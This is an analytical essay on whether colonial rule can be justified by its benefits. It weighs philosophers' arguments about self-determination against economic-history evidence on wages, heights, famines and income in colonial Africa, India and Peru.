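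People who have suffered under a government may also reasonably withhold their support after it reforms. Stilz compares them to a woman whose alcoholic husband has become sober and loving. She may still want to leave, and his good behaviour gives him no right to stop her. This is a strong reply to anyone who defends colonial rule by citing its last and most generous decades.

The argument depends on what people value. Albert Einstein reportedly said he regarded allegiance to a government as a business matter, like dealing with a life insurance company. Stilz concedes that if most people felt that way, the objection to continuing just and democratic imperial rule would be much weaker. She expects, plausibly, that most people would protest loudly against even a benevolent annexation.

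Stilz's example of a conquest that became legitimate is less convincing. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. She cites a statehood referendum in which 93 per cent voted in favour (she dates it to 1954, but it took place in 1959). The ballot did not offer independence, and by then Native Hawaiians were a minority of the population. The vote shows that most residents preferred statehood to remaining a territory, but it does not show that the conquered people had come to accept the conquest.

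In *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, the philosopher Massimo Renzo (2019) gives a simpler example of how someone can be wronged despite getting a good result. Suppose Renzo and his wife disagree about how to raise their children, and a stranger forces them to do it Renzo's way. Renzo gets what he wanted, but the stranger has still wronged him, because he wanted the decision to be made by him and his wife. In the same way, a colonial government could wrong even subjects who liked its policies.

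Renzo argues that a colony continues to act as a political community, since its people pay taxes, obey courts and cooperate with officials, but they no longer control its decisions. He compares colonial rule to hypnosis, in which the victim acts but someone else controls the choice. On this view indirect rule is also wrong, because even partial control replaces the community's own decision.

Legal guardianship is a closer comparison than hypnosis, because colonial subjects knew who was in charge and hypnotised people may not. A guardian can sign contracts in an adult's name while the adult is aware of it and unable to object. The comparison also fits Renzo's point that colonies could not make their own treaties or demand redress, because colonial powers held legal authority over them.

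Many colonised peoples had lived under kings they did not choose. Renzo argues that colonial rule wronged them even if they had no self-government to lose, just as a stronger hypnotist who takes over from the one controlling you wrongs you too. That is true, but it gives no reason to think foreign rulers are worse than local tyrants. Renzo says the two wrongs differ in kind, because foreign rule comes from outside the community and local tyranny from within, but admits that the victims may not care.

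### Unequal terms

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, Lea Ypi argues that people who form a political association owe each other equal and reciprocal terms, both when they create it and as they run it. She compares colonial rule to forced marriage. In her example, your parents marry you to a drinker who rules the household harshly, realise their mistake, and force you to marry a richer and more handsome man instead. The new husband is better, but you had no more say in the second marriage than in the first.

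Ypi allows that better principles within an imposed association might offset the wrong of imposing it, when the question is how to act rather than what is wrong with colonialism. By better principles she means equal and reciprocal treatment, not higher incomes, so the concession would not cover a colonial government that doubled wages but denied its subjects the vote.

Ypi also disagrees with Stilz about full citizenship. She thinks France is not currently wronging the people of Martinique and Guadeloupe, because they are French citizens with full political rights. Stilz would also ask whether they affirm their union with France. Neither view justifies a government that offers prosperity in place of political rights. But Ypi's argument won't persuade many defenders of empire, since she asks readers at the outset to grant that colonialism is wrong.

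### From competent adults to peoples

A more familiar principle, that benefiting a competent adult does not justify forcing the benefit on them, leads to the same conclusion. A surgeon wrongs a competent adult by operating on them after they refuse, even if the operation succeeds. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill wrote that a person's own good was not a sufficient reason to compel him, but he made an exception for children and what he called backward societies. That exception let him defend both individual liberty and despotism in India.

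In 2025 the philosophers Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan argued that the fundamental wrong of colonialism was the belief that its subjects were not competent adults. The philosopher Daniel Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, replies that some terrible colonial ventures did not depend on this belief. James I's charter for Virginia called the inhabitants "Infidels and Savages", but also let the colonists mint coins to trade with them. France justified invading Algeria by citing a diplomatic quarrel in which the ruler of Algiers struck the French consul.

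The Virginia example is weak, because someone can think a people able to trade but unfit to govern themselves, as Mill thought of Indians. But Weltman is right that a king who wants gold needs no opinion about the competence of the local people. A ruler who claims to govern competent people for their own good, without asking them, must explain why their judgement doesn't count. So the belief that colonised people were unfit to govern themselves may not explain colonialism in general, but the defence of colonial rule by its benefits depends heavily on it.

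A people refusing foreign rule differs from a patient refusing surgery in two ways. The patient mostly risks their own life, but when a people's leaders or its majority refuse foreign rule, others may suffer for the decision, such as slaves whom the foreigners would have freed. The members of a people can also disagree about whether to refuse. The economist David Friedman argues in an October 2023 Substack post that a territory's right to govern itself really means the right of some inhabitants to rule all of them, including those who object. He sees no reason why the support of 51 per cent of a group should entitle anyone to make decisions for the other 49 per cent.

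Friedman's objection is a serious problem for anyone who treats a nation as a single person, but it gives foreign rulers no better claim. If 51 per cent of the inhabitants have no right to govern the rest, neither does a governor whom none of them chose. Stilz and Renzo also do not need to treat nations as persons. Stilz says she would feel disrespected if a dean overruled her department's hiring vote, even to appoint the candidate she preferred. Her department is not a person, and many of its members disagree, but they still have an interest in deciding together.

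The principle therefore applies to peoples as well as persons, but less strongly. Benefits alone can't give outsiders a right to rule, because the people they rule are competent adults whose consent they could have sought. But a people's refusal has less force than a patient's, which is nearly absolute, because a people's refusal also binds those who would have chosen differently. The more those people would suffer as a result, the less force the refusal has, which makes extreme misrule the hardest case for the principle.

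### Is colonialism wrong in itself?

Some philosophers who condemn colonialism reject the claim in step 2 that imposed rule wrongs people even when it governs well. Laura Valentini, in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism*, asks who suffers this wrong. If it is each individual who has not consented, then almost every government commits it, because hardly anyone has consented to the state they were born in. Even Sweden would count as a colonial power if a few anarchists there did not consent to its rule.

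The other possibility is that the colonised group suffers the wrong, as an agent with its own will. Valentini thinks groups matter morally only because they serve the legitimate interests of individuals. A tyranny may strongly oppose a foreign takeover that its people would welcome, and she sees no reason why the tyranny's will should count.

Renzo denies that we must choose between individuals and groups when saying whom foreign rule wrongs. Outsiders wrong the group by taking away its power to decide, and thereby wrong its members, who have an interest in deciding together. He cites Han van Wietmarschen's *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) as another argument that the choice is false. This reply works against the anarchist example, since Renzo does not require everyone to consent, but it does not explain the tyranny example.

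Valentini tests her view by imagining that Sweden peacefully takes over Canada and Canadians keep their civil liberties, services and equal political rights. She offers two possible answers to whether Sweden has wronged them if their society is as just as before. Sweden may not have wronged them, and people feel otherwise because real takeovers are nearly always violent and predatory. Or it may have, because Canadians have a legitimate interest in making their own institutions or in having others respect their procedures. But that interest counts only if Canada was reasonably just before the takeover. She thinks many colonised societies probably were not reasonably just, and says the same of their colonisers.

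Valentini's standard may rule out too many claims to self-government, including Britain's. In 1850 British law denied the vote to all women and most men. If that made Britain less than reasonably just, then by this standard its people had no interest in self-government that a more just invader needed to respect. A lower standard would protect Britain's claim, but it would also protect the claims of many societies Britain conquered. People in an unjust country can also have an interest in reforming it themselves.

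Valentini's argument gives little support to a defence of colonial rule based on welfare. She says that a takeover cannot be wrongful if it makes a society more just, which is different from making it richer. She also calls colonialism "morally abhorrent" for its racism, violence and denial of equal status. A colonial government that raised incomes under racially discriminatory laws would not meet her condition.

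Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, goes further and argues that colonialism is wrong only because of its effects. As a cosmopolitan, he thinks people have moral duties to everyone, regardless of borders. He imagines starving Afghans who take over part of Colorado to grow food, then set up a peaceful democracy that respects everyone's rights. He doubts the Coloradans would have the kind of complaint that actual colonial subjects had.

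The Afghan case may show that desperate need can justify taking land, but the need is the Afghans' own. It doesn't support the idea that outsiders may rule people because those people will benefit. Weltman's example of an international coalition stopping a genocide in the United States comes closer, but the justification there is rescue from mass murder, not a higher standard of living.

Weltman's criticism of Ypi is stronger. In her forced-marriage example, the quality of either husband makes no difference, so force alone must make the marriage wrong. He concludes that her argument really depends on a right to self-determination. If that right is strong enough to rule out every possible case of colonialism, he argues, it also lets countries close their borders and refuse to share their wealth with poorer ones, and lets rich regions secede to stop paying taxes.

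A weaker right avoids those results. Stilz holds that other interests, including the interest in avoiding civil war, can outweigh the interest in self-determination. But a right that can be outweighed doesn't establish that colonial rule is wrong in every conceivable case. Weltman points out that in a 2019 book Stilz allows outsiders to govern temporarily after a justified military intervention, until the people can set up a decent government of their own.

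The difference matters little for actual colonial rule, because Weltman defends no historical colony and says that none ever met a cosmopolitan standard of justice. But his moral verdict depends on the historical record, and Wong's does not. If a historian found a colony that had protected everyone's rights and shared its wealth fairly, Weltman would have no objection to it in principle. Wong, Stilz and Renzo would still ask whether its people had been equals in it, had accepted it, or had made its decisions.

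Weltman adds that anti-colonial movements often complained mainly about the effects of colonial rule. He cites the 1930 declaration demanding complete independence, in which the Indian National Congress accused Britain of ruining India economically, politically, culturally and spiritually. But the same sentence begins with the charge that Britain had "deprived the Indian people of their freedom". The two complaints are compatible, and Naoroji had made both in 1906.

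### Deaths after independence

Friedman also argues that self-determination has led to a great many deaths. By his figures, civil wars in Nigeria and Rwanda each killed about a million people after independence, and those in Sudan killed two to four million. He finds comparable death rates before independence only in Leopold's Congo. He accepts that wars to prevent independence arguably count against colonial rule, but the deadliest he lists, in Algeria, killed almost 200,000. He concludes that self-determination appears to have had bad consequences, based on this limited evidence.

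The comparison leaves out famine. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people under British rule, and British wartime policies made it worse. In East Africa after 1905, German troops destroyed crops to suppress the Maji Maji rebellion, causing a famine that, by some estimates, helped kill as many as 300,000 people. Friedman also calls his figures death rates but gives totals, even though Africa's population had grown several times over since 1900. One reader objected in the comments that he had ignored the end of German and Japanese rule in the Second World War, which would add heavily to the other side of the comparison.

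It is also hard to say which deaths to attribute to independence. Friedman gives a range of 200,000 to two million for the number of people killed in the partition of India. Those killings happened as Britain left, along a border that a British lawyer had drawn. The Rwandan genocide came 32 years after Belgian rule ended, but the killers used ethnic identity cards that Belgium had introduced.

Even a better count would not show that colonial powers had a right to rule. It could affect how quickly they should have left, since a people's claim to independence might have to wait if mass killing were the likely result. But a government that wanted to stay for that reason would have needed evidence at the time that killing was likely and that its presence would prevent it, which totals from decades later can't provide.

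### Independence without a test of readiness

In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States. Paragraph 3 declares that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". This is the closest international law comes to step 3 of the argument.

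The UN Charter of 1945 called on colonial powers to develop self-government according to each territory's circumstances and "stages of advancement". That left them to judge when their subjects were ready, which was the old weakness of trusteeship. Paragraph 3 of the UN's 1960 declaration on colonial independence says that a lack of preparation should never serve as a "pretext" for delaying independence. Preparation may still matter, and a people may still ask for more time, but the ruling power can't use unreadiness as a reason to stay. A colonial government might have answered that its concern was sincere and therefore not a pretext, but paragraph 5 also called for immediate steps to transfer power, without conditions or reservations.

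General Assembly resolutions are formally only recommendations, but the International Court of Justice found in its 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Islands that Resolution 1514 had stated a rule of customary international law on self-determination.

The resolution is narrower than the moral argument behind it. Paragraph 6 protects the territorial integrity of countries, so in practice whole colonies became independent within borders that the colonial powers had mostly drawn, but minorities inside them did not. Stilz thinks anyone who supports decolonisation for her reasons should also take seriously the claims of indigenous peoples, Scotland and Quebec.

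A day later the Assembly adopted Resolution 1541, which allowed a territory to join an existing state instead of becoming independent. The territory first had to reach "an advanced stage of self-government", and its people had to choose to join through an informed and democratic process. So the Assembly kept a test of readiness for joining another state but not for independence.

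## Living standards under colonial rule, and the choice of comparison

Wong's and Stilz's objections to colonial rule don't depend on whether it raised incomes, but Gilley's and Ferguson's arguments do, as does the criticism that it kept people poor. Since about 2000, economic historians have gathered much better evidence on wages and heights, largely from colonial archives. It shows that living standards rose in many African colonies under colonial rule, though unevenly and often late. Whether colonial rule caused the rise depends on what would have happened without it, and researchers who accept the same figures disagree about that.

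### Wages in British Africa

Frankema and van Waijenburg (2012), in *Structural Impediments to African Growth?*, compiled the wages of unskilled African men in nine cities under British rule between 1880 and 1965. To compare them, they worked out how much of a bare subsistence diet each wage would buy. Their yearly basket for one adult holds 185 kilograms of maize, or an equivalent amount of a cheaper local staple, with 3 kilograms of meat, some palm oil and sugar, cotton cloth, soap and fuel. It provides about 1,940 calories a day. They assume that a family needs three baskets and that a man works 312 days a year:

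welfare ratio = (daily wage × 312) ÷ (3 × yearly cost of one basket)

At a ratio of 1, one man's wage just keeps his family alive.

| Welfare ratio | First decade recorded | 1930s | 1950s | 1960s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accra** (Gold Coast) | 1.9 (1880s) | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| **Freetown** (Sierra Leone) | 1.5 (1880s) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| **Bathurst** (the Gambia) | 2.5 (1880s) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
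| **Lagos** (Nigeria) | 2.3 (1880s) | 3.2 | no data | no data |
| **Port Louis** (Mauritius) | 1.4 (1880s) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| **Nairobi** (Kenya) | 1.3 (1900s) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| **Kampala** (Uganda) | 1.2 (1900s) | 1.7 | 1.7 | no data |
| **Zomba** (Nyasaland) | 0.6 (1900s) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| **Dar es Salaam** (Tanganyika) | 1.9 (1920s) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Frankema and van Waijenburg conclude that real wages rose in all nine colonies. Wages were higher at the end of each series than at the start, but in some places nearly all of the rise came in the last few years. A labourer in Bathurst could buy hardly more in the 1950s than in the 1880s, and one in Dar es Salaam could buy less in the 1950s than in the 1920s. Wages began to outpace prices after 1945, when trade unions and independence movements were gaining influence and governments were setting minimum wages. Some of the best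 figures from the colonial period therefore partly reflect pressure to end colonial rule. Accra's 5.1 comes from after the colonial period, because Ghana became independent in 1957.

Accra is still a strong case of improvement. Its ratio more than doubled between the 1880s and the 1950s, and West African city workers could buy two to three times as much as workers in East Asia's large cities. African farmers growing cocoa for export created much of the demand for labour.

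The gap between West and East Africa is almost as important as the rise. Between 1900 and 1940 the ratio averaged 2.7 in the West African cities and 1.4 in the East African ones, although Britain ruled both. The gap already existed when colonial rule began, because West Africans had traded with Europe for centuries and employers there had to compete with what people could earn from exports.

British policy then helped maintain the gap. East African governments relied on flat taxes on huts and adults, which forced many men to find paid work. Uganda's poll tax for 1938 equalled a year's wages for about 64,000 labourers. In Kenya the government also transferred about 7 per cent of the farmland, including much of the best, to Europeans, and some of the Africans who lost their land went to Nairobi to look for work.

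A rise from the 1880s also doesn't show much about earlier living standards. Rönnbäck (2014), in *Living standards on the pre-colonial Gold Coast*, estimated living standards for canoemen who worked for the Royal African Company in the eighteenth century. Carvalhal and Palma (2024), in *Living Standards in Angola, 1760-1975*, put that estimate at a ratio of about 0.7. If that is comparable with Accra's 1.9, wages on this coast had more than doubled by about a decade after Britain founded the colony in 1874.

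All these figures are for men with paid work in towns. Rural wages were mostly between 50% and 100% of urban wages, but most people in the countryside lived mainly on their own crops and animals.

### Heights in Kenya

Height data include people who never earned a wage. Adult height depends partly on diet and illness in early childhood, so the average height of people born in a given decade is a rough measure of living conditions in that decade.

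*Towards an Objective Account of Nutrition and Health in Colonial Kenya* (Moradi 2008) uses heights from the army records of 1,667 Kenyans, most of whom enlisted during the Second World War. To extend the series, Moradi added measurements published in 1913 and 1931 and heights from a 2003 survey of women, which he converted into male equivalents. He also corrected statistically for the absence of short men, whom the army rejected.

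Average heights changed little between people born around 1880, before British rule, and those born around 1910. From about 1920 they rose by 0.7 centimetres a decade among the Kikuyu, 0.5 among the Kalenjin and Luhya, and 0.3 among the Luo. The Kamba, who lived on dry land and suffered repeated droughts, did not grow taller. Surprisingly, the Kikuyu gained the most height even though they lost land to settlers. They had started as the shortest of the groups, with a diet that included little milk.

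Moradi concludes that, however bad colonial policies were, the period brought significant net progress in nutrition and health. The evidence supports this well as a description of what happened. But heights kept rising at almost the same pace after independence in 1963, so the rise probably had causes common to both periods, such as better medicine and growing trade in food.

Kenya's colonial government deserves some credit for medical care. Its hospitals for Africans treated 130,000 patients in 1920 and a million in 1948, and a campaign against yaws, a disfiguring skin and bone disease, reached more than 700,000 people. Local taxes, including those Africans paid, funded the health service. Infant mortality in African areas was somewhere between 300 and 500 per 1,000 births in the 1920s, and the national rate was 147 in the early 1950s.

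Kenya also shows how misleading average income can be. Moradi cites an estimate that income per head grew by 3.1 per cent a year between 1914 and 1964, which would have more than quadrupled it, but the welfare ratio of an unskilled African in Nairobi less than doubled. Unless the income estimate is much too high, most of the difference must have gone to other people, including settlers, Asian merchants and the more successful African farmers.

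### Forced labour in Angola and Mozambique

Forced wage labour in Portugal's African colonies came to include most working-age men and lasted until the early 1960s, according to *Firm profitability and forced wage labour in Portuguese Africa* (Jones and Gibbon, 2024). Pay was very low even by colonial standards. *Living standards and forced labour* (Dolan, 2025) found that until 1960 workers' welfare ratios in Angola and Mozambique were notably below those in other African colonies, and that the gap had widened after the Second World War. After Portugal unexpectedly abolished forced labour in 1961, workers made gains within a few years that had taken decades elsewhere.

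Diamang, Angola's diamond company, kept unusually good records of this change. In *Welfare Experiences of Portuguese Angolan Miners*, Dolan (2023) estimates that before 1960 a full year's pay there, including the worker's rations, bought on average about three quarters of what a family needed to survive (a ratio of 0.75). Wives and children had to grow much of their own food while the men were away. By 1972 the ratio was 3.9. The basket of goods cost about the same in 1974 as in 1960, so the rise came almost entirely from higher pay.

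The rise in Angolan wages was one of the fastest improvements in living standards under any colonial government, and a defender of Portuguese rule could fairly cite it. But much of it came from ending forced labour, which the same government had upheld for decades. Dolan links the change to the sudden appearance of independent African states on Angola's borders. Angolans had also begun an armed revolt against Portugal in 1961. The rise in wages is therefore better evidence of how much workers had lost to forced labour than of any benefit from Portuguese rule.

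Longer records from Angola's port cities show that conditions could also worsen for most of a century. Carvalhal and Palma found that the ratio for African labourers in Benguela fell from 2.7 in the first decade of the nineteenth century to about 1 between 1860 and 1890. After Portugal banned slave exports in 1836, slaveholders kept more enslaved people in Angola, and this enslaved labour pushed down the wages of free workers. In Luanda, the ratio for unskilled Europeans reached about 6 in the 1940s, far above that for Africans.

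### Famine and income in India

India had far more people than all of Britain's African colonies put together, and its record is worse. Ferguson puts growth in income per head there at 14 per cent over 190 years, which is close to stagnation. Moradi notes that Indians' heights also stagnated, at very low levels.

Averages also leave out famine. Historians' estimates of deaths in the famine of 1876–78 range from about six to ten million, and another six million or more people died in the famines between 1896 and 1902. There was no other famine on that scale until Bengal in 1943. Those who died are missing from later figures for wages or heights, and wages can even rise after a famine because fewer workers are left.

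Drought caused the crop failures, and famines had also killed millions under the Mughals, notably in 1630–32. The dispute is whether the British government could have prevented more of the deaths. Tirthankar Roy, in The Spectator's *Did European rule in Asia and Africa really make colonised people poorer?* (2026), rejects the idea that colonial states were all-powerful and let people die out of indifference. He stresses their small revenues, weak tax systems and dependence on local intermediaries.

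Weakness can't be the whole explanation. When the rains failed in Bihar in 1873–74, officials imported nearly half a million tons of rice from Burma, and very few people starved. Critics attacked the cost. In 1877 Sir Richard Temple, who had run that relief effort, cut the daily relief wage in Madras to a pound of grain and one anna, a small coin. The later famine covered a much larger area and would have been harder to relieve, but the government also chose to spend less per person than it had in Bihar.

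The most popular statistic about British India is its share of the world economy. In *Inglorious Empire*, Shashi Tharoor says British rule caused this share to fall from 27 per cent in 1700 to 3 per cent in 1947, and he has called for symbolic reparations of £1 a year. The fall was real, whatever the exact figures, but a country's share can fall while its people get richer. If Indian output had doubled while world output rose tenfold, India's share would have dropped from 27 to 5.4 per cent. The large share in 1700 also did not mean that Indians were rich, because India had a large share of the world's people. Roy replied to Tharoor that Indian wages and incomes were already low by European standards.

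The falling share shows that India missed most of the growth that industry brought to Europe and North America, but not whether India would have industrialised without British rule.

### Three answers for India

*Colonial Persistence* (Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) shows how much the estimated effect of British rule on India's growth depends on the comparison. It plots India's income per head against that of several countries and marks 1757, the year of the Battle of Plassey, as one possible start of colonial rule. The effect was modest if India is compared with China, where colonisation came later and was lighter. It was negative if the comparison is with Thailand, which no European power colonised, and positive if it is with India's own trend between 1600 and 1750, extended to 1947.

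Their chart uses data from the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. Maddison's own late estimates, in 1990 dollars per head, give a rough idea of the sizes involved:

| | 1820 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **India** | 533 | 673 | 619 |
| **China** | 600 | 552 | 448 |
| **Thailand** | 570 | 841 | 817 |
| **United Kingdom** | 1,706 | 4,921 | 6,939 |

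Thai income rose by 43 per cent between 1820 and 1950. If India's had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about $760, so its actual income was 19 per cent lower. Chinese income fell by a quarter. If India's had done the same, it would have ended at about $400, so its actual income was 56 per cent higher. Over 130 years, that 56 per cent gap amounts to a difference in growth of about a third of a percentage point a year.

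*India and the great divergence* estimates that Indian income fell from about $680 in 1600 to about $570 in 1750. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have been about $450 in 1947. Actual income that year was more than a third higher than that.

These calculations are only as reliable as their starting figures, and those for 1820 are partly guesswork. Starting in 1820 also leaves out the first six decades of British rule. Better data would not remove the main disagreement, which depends on a judgment about whether India without Britain would have resembled China, Thailand or its own past.

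### Problems with each comparison

Projecting an earlier trend forward assumes that nothing else would have changed. Indian incomes fell while the Mughal Empire was breaking up, but they could not have kept falling indefinitely without mass starvation.

Trends in single industries don't help much in estimating what incomes would have been without colonial rule. Fenske and colleagues consider projecting India's textile exports forward from the eighteenth century, but point out that those exports did not move with national income between 1600 and 1870.

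Most of Africa has hardly any measured precolonial trend to project into the colonial period. Austin, Baten and van Leeuwen measured one using the heights of men from what are now northern Ghana and Burkina Faso, most of whom the Dutch army had bought from slave owners. Average heights were flat for those born between 1800 and 1830 and fell sharply for those born in the 1840s. Anyone who projected the 1840s decline forward would estimate a large gain from colonial rule, while anyone who projected the earlier flat trend would estimate a smaller one.

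Uncolonised countries such as those on Gilley's list were not a random sample, so comparing colonies with them could bias the result in either direction. Japan had a capable state that could resist and reform, so a comparison with it would make colonial rule look worse than it was. Other places may have escaped colonisation because they were too poor or mountainous to be worth conquering, and comparing colonies with them would make colonial rule look better than it was.

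Another weakness of Thailand and China as comparisons is that neither was free of imperial pressure. In 1855 Britain made Thailand accept a treaty that capped its import duties at 3 per cent. China fought two wars with Britain over trade and opened its ports under treaties it had not wanted. By 1950 China had also been through a Japanese invasion and a civil war, which helps explain why British India looks good by comparison.

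Some researchers try to reduce this bias by matching each colony with an uncolonised country that resembled it in other ways. *Evaluating the Impact of Colonialism on Economic Development* used this method and found that colonialism had a negative effect that was "miniscule in economic terms". But matching can correct only for measured differences, and there are very few uncolonised countries.

Comparing one coloniser with another avoids the problem that few countries were never colonised. Angolan labourers reached Accra's 1880 welfare ratio only in about 1910, and they did worse than workers in Dutch-ruled Java for most of the nineteenth century. This is good evidence that Portuguese rule was worse for workers than British or Dutch rule, but it can't show that British rule was better than no colonial rule. Gilley found the same limit in the settler-mortality study.

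The comparison is risky even as a ranking of empires, because each empire ruled different kinds of places. Britain governed both Accra and Zomba, where wages differed greatly. It also governed India, where 17 per cent of people could read and write at independence, and Sri Lanka, where 60 per cent could, according to Roy.

The best comparison here is with trade and other contact without foreign rule, because colonial rule should get credit only for what it added to that contact. Nobody can observe this alternative directly, and people imagine it very differently. Biggar's version includes European adventurers under no government's control. In a more optimistic version, African and Asian rulers buy railways and hire foreign engineers, as Japan did.

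### Heldring and Robinson on Africa

Heldring and Robinson (2012), in *Colonialism and Economic Development in Africa*, make the fullest attempt to work out this alternative. They accept that average incomes, heights, schooling and life expectancy rose in colonial Africa, but call its economic growth "extremely modest". They assume that without colonial rule Africans would have kept the outside contacts they had before the 1880s and gained later ones. On this assumption, missionaries would still have built schools, the League of Nations would have tried to abolish forced labour, and the World Health Organization would have spread medical technology.

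Their best evidence for this assumption comes from after independence, when measures of health and education rose in Uganda under the murderous dictatorship of Idi Amin and in the Central African Republic under Jean-Bédel Bokassa. Neither ruler cared much about development. If living standards could improve under those governments because of changes elsewhere in the world, a similar improvement under a colonial governor is weak evidence that he caused it.

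Heldring and Robinson then divide the colonies into three types, each with its own counterfactual:

| Type of colony | Examples | Without colonial rule | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Centralised African states** | Ghana, Botswana, Rwanda | States would have gone on consolidating and adopting technology | Clearly held back |
| **White settlement** | South Africa, Zimbabwe, Kenya | Africans would have kept their land and living standards would have risen slowly | Clearly held back |
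| **Everywhere else** | Somalia, Nigeria, Uganda | Political institutions would have changed little | Hard to argue for a gain |

In centralised states such as Asante, in modern Ghana, they argue that colonial rule stopped political development. It also made chiefs answerable to the colonial government rather than their own people, which left these countries with more predatory rulers after independence. In settler colonies, they emphasise the loss of land, which they think may have cut African living standards by about half. For the remaining colonies, they concede that Britain may have brought some stability, for instance by ending wars between Ugandan kingdoms. But they argue that Britain left Uganda without a workable political settlement, which led to decades of dictatorship and civil war after independence in 1962 and reversed any such gain.

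Heldring and Robinson conclude that the effect of colonial rule on African development was "probably" negative throughout. In a shorter summary, they write that it is difficult to argue that any country in sub-Saharan Africa is more developed today because Europeans colonised it.

The argument is strongest for southern Africa, where Africans lost most of their land and real-wage studies also point to falling living standards. It fits Kenya less well. The essay cites Moradi's work on the heights of army recruits as evidence of improvement outside the settler colonies, although it lists Kenya as a settler colony. Land seizures may have made Kenyans poorer than they would otherwise have been, but the recruits' heights show no general fall.

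Ethiopia is a problem for the claim about centralised states. Heldring and Robinson list it with the colonies, but apart from the brief Italian occupation it was a centralised African state that developed on its own, and it was still very poor at the end of the twentieth century. They point to its fast growth since then, which gives some support to their view that a centralised state eventually helps a country develop. They also say that assuming earlier political development would have continued is enough to show that the centralised states that were colonised would be more developed today, but Ethiopia's twentieth century suggests that it is not enough.

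They also treat the period after independence unevenly. They attribute much of the economic decline to institutions that colonial rule left behind, but much of the improvement in health to international organisations. Each attribution is reasonable, but together the two make it very hard for any colony's record to count in favour of colonial rule. A defender could reverse them by blaming the decline on new rulers and crediting the improvement to colonial clinics. Researchers need evidence about particular institutions and clinics to choose between the two accounts.

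Even so, Heldring and Robinson's argument is stronger than one that relies on rising wages or heights alone. They assume that medicine and trade would have reached Africa anyway, which is more plausible than assuming that Africa would have stayed as it was in 1885. Their conclusion is probably right for southern Africa and for states such as Asante. For places like Somalia, the evidence hardly supports a verdict either way.

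### Roy's objection to every comparison

Roy thinks it is a mistake to compare colonial India with an uncolonised India. He calls the counterfactual "logically incoherent" because it compares a real country with "a set of fictions". India consisted of about 600 polities in 1750 and two in 1950, and colonial rule also produced most modern borders in Africa and Asia.

The people of Bengal needed food however many states they lived in, so we can ask how well they would have eaten without British rule. Heldring and Robinson do something similar for Sierra Leone, where they imagine several Mende states instead of one country. The answer for India may be unknowable because there are 600 possible political histories, but the question still makes sense.

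Roy's second argument is that the income gap predates colonial rule. By his rough figures, income per head in India in 1600 was already only about 60 per cent of Western Europe's, and in tropical Africa 47 per cent. If empire had created global inequality, he argues, incomes should have been about equal beforehand. He thinks geography, especially poor soils and unreliable rain, explains more of the gap than empire does.

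The early gap shows that colonial rule did not cause all of India's poverty relative to Europe, but it does not explain why the gap later grew so much. On Maddison's figures, Indian income per head fell from 31 per cent of Britain's in 1820 to 9 per cent in 1950. India's soil and monsoon did not change enough to account for that. The ratio fell mostly because British income rose as Britain industrialised, which again raises the question of whether an independent India would have shared in that industrialisation. Roy himself says that colonial policies often made environmental problems worse.

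Roy says that it is impossible to weigh all the harms of colonial rule to Indians against all its benefits. He applies this mainly to those who say that empire drained India, but it applies equally to claims of benefit. If nobody can say how India would have developed without Britain, then Ferguson can't say that most Indians would have been worse off under the Mughals, and Gilley can't say that colonial rule was objectively beneficial. Roy's own account also includes claims about benefits that need a counterfactual.

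Roy writes that Indian industrial capitalism grew "because of the opportunities" the empire created. Indian merchants built a large cotton industry in Bombay with imported machinery and foreign expertise. But Japan was not under British rule, and its firms bought the same kind of machinery from Lancashire. By the 1930s Japan was exporting more cotton cloth than Britain. To show that India's mills grew because of the empire, Roy would have to say what Indian merchants would have done without it.

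If Roy is right that no total can be calculated, this is a problem both for people who justify colonial rule by the welfare it produced and for people who demand compensation for the income it destroyed, because both have to show that it had the effect they claim.

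## What studies of particular colonial policies found

Persistence studies use statistics to measure how a past event or policy affects outcomes long afterwards. For example, researchers can compare a district where a colonial government forced people to work with a similar district nearby where it did not. Fenske and colleagues suspect that nobody can credibly estimate how a whole country like India would have developed without colonial rule, so their review concentrates on smaller questions, such as the effect of one labour draft in one part of Peru. The answers to these questions are more reliable, but researchers cannot combine them into an overall verdict on colonial rule.

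### Forced mine labour in Peru

From 1573 to 1812, Spain made more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men at a time to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Some men travelled 1,000 kilometres each way, and the mines were more than 4,000 metres above sea level. All communities outside a fixed boundary were exempt from this labour draft, called the *mita*.

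Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared living standards on the two sides of the boundary nearly two centuries after the mita ended. Her method, regression discontinuity, assumes that all other influences on living standards change gradually across the boundary, so that a sudden jump there reflects the mita. Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where altitude and ethnicity also change suddenly, so she used only a stretch in southern Peru where they don't. Spanish tax and population records from just before 1573 also show no difference between the two sides of that stretch.

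In simplified form, her equation is:

*c* = *α* + *γ* mita + *βX* + *f*(location) + *φ* + *ε*

Here *c* is the outcome, such as a household's consumption, and "mita" is 1 for districts that had to send men and 0 for the rest. *X* covers altitude, slope and household make-up, *f*(location) accounts for gradual change across the map, and *φ* allows for differences between four segments of the boundary. *α* is a constant, and *ε* is the variation the other terms don't explain. The coefficient of interest is *γ*, the jump in the outcome at the boundary.

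Household consumption in 2001 was about 25 per cent lower on the mita side, and stunted growth among schoolchildren was about 6 percentage points more common. The result for children is more reliable because the height records cover about four times as many districts as the household survey.

Dell attributes the damage to differences in land ownership. Large estates would have competed with the mines for workers, so the colonial government restricted them in mita districts. Elsewhere, estate owners lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use to reach markets. After the mita ended, independent Peru abolished communal landholding in the old mita districts without giving peasants titles they could enforce, and confiscations and revolts followed. Part of the damage therefore depended on what a Peruvian government did later.

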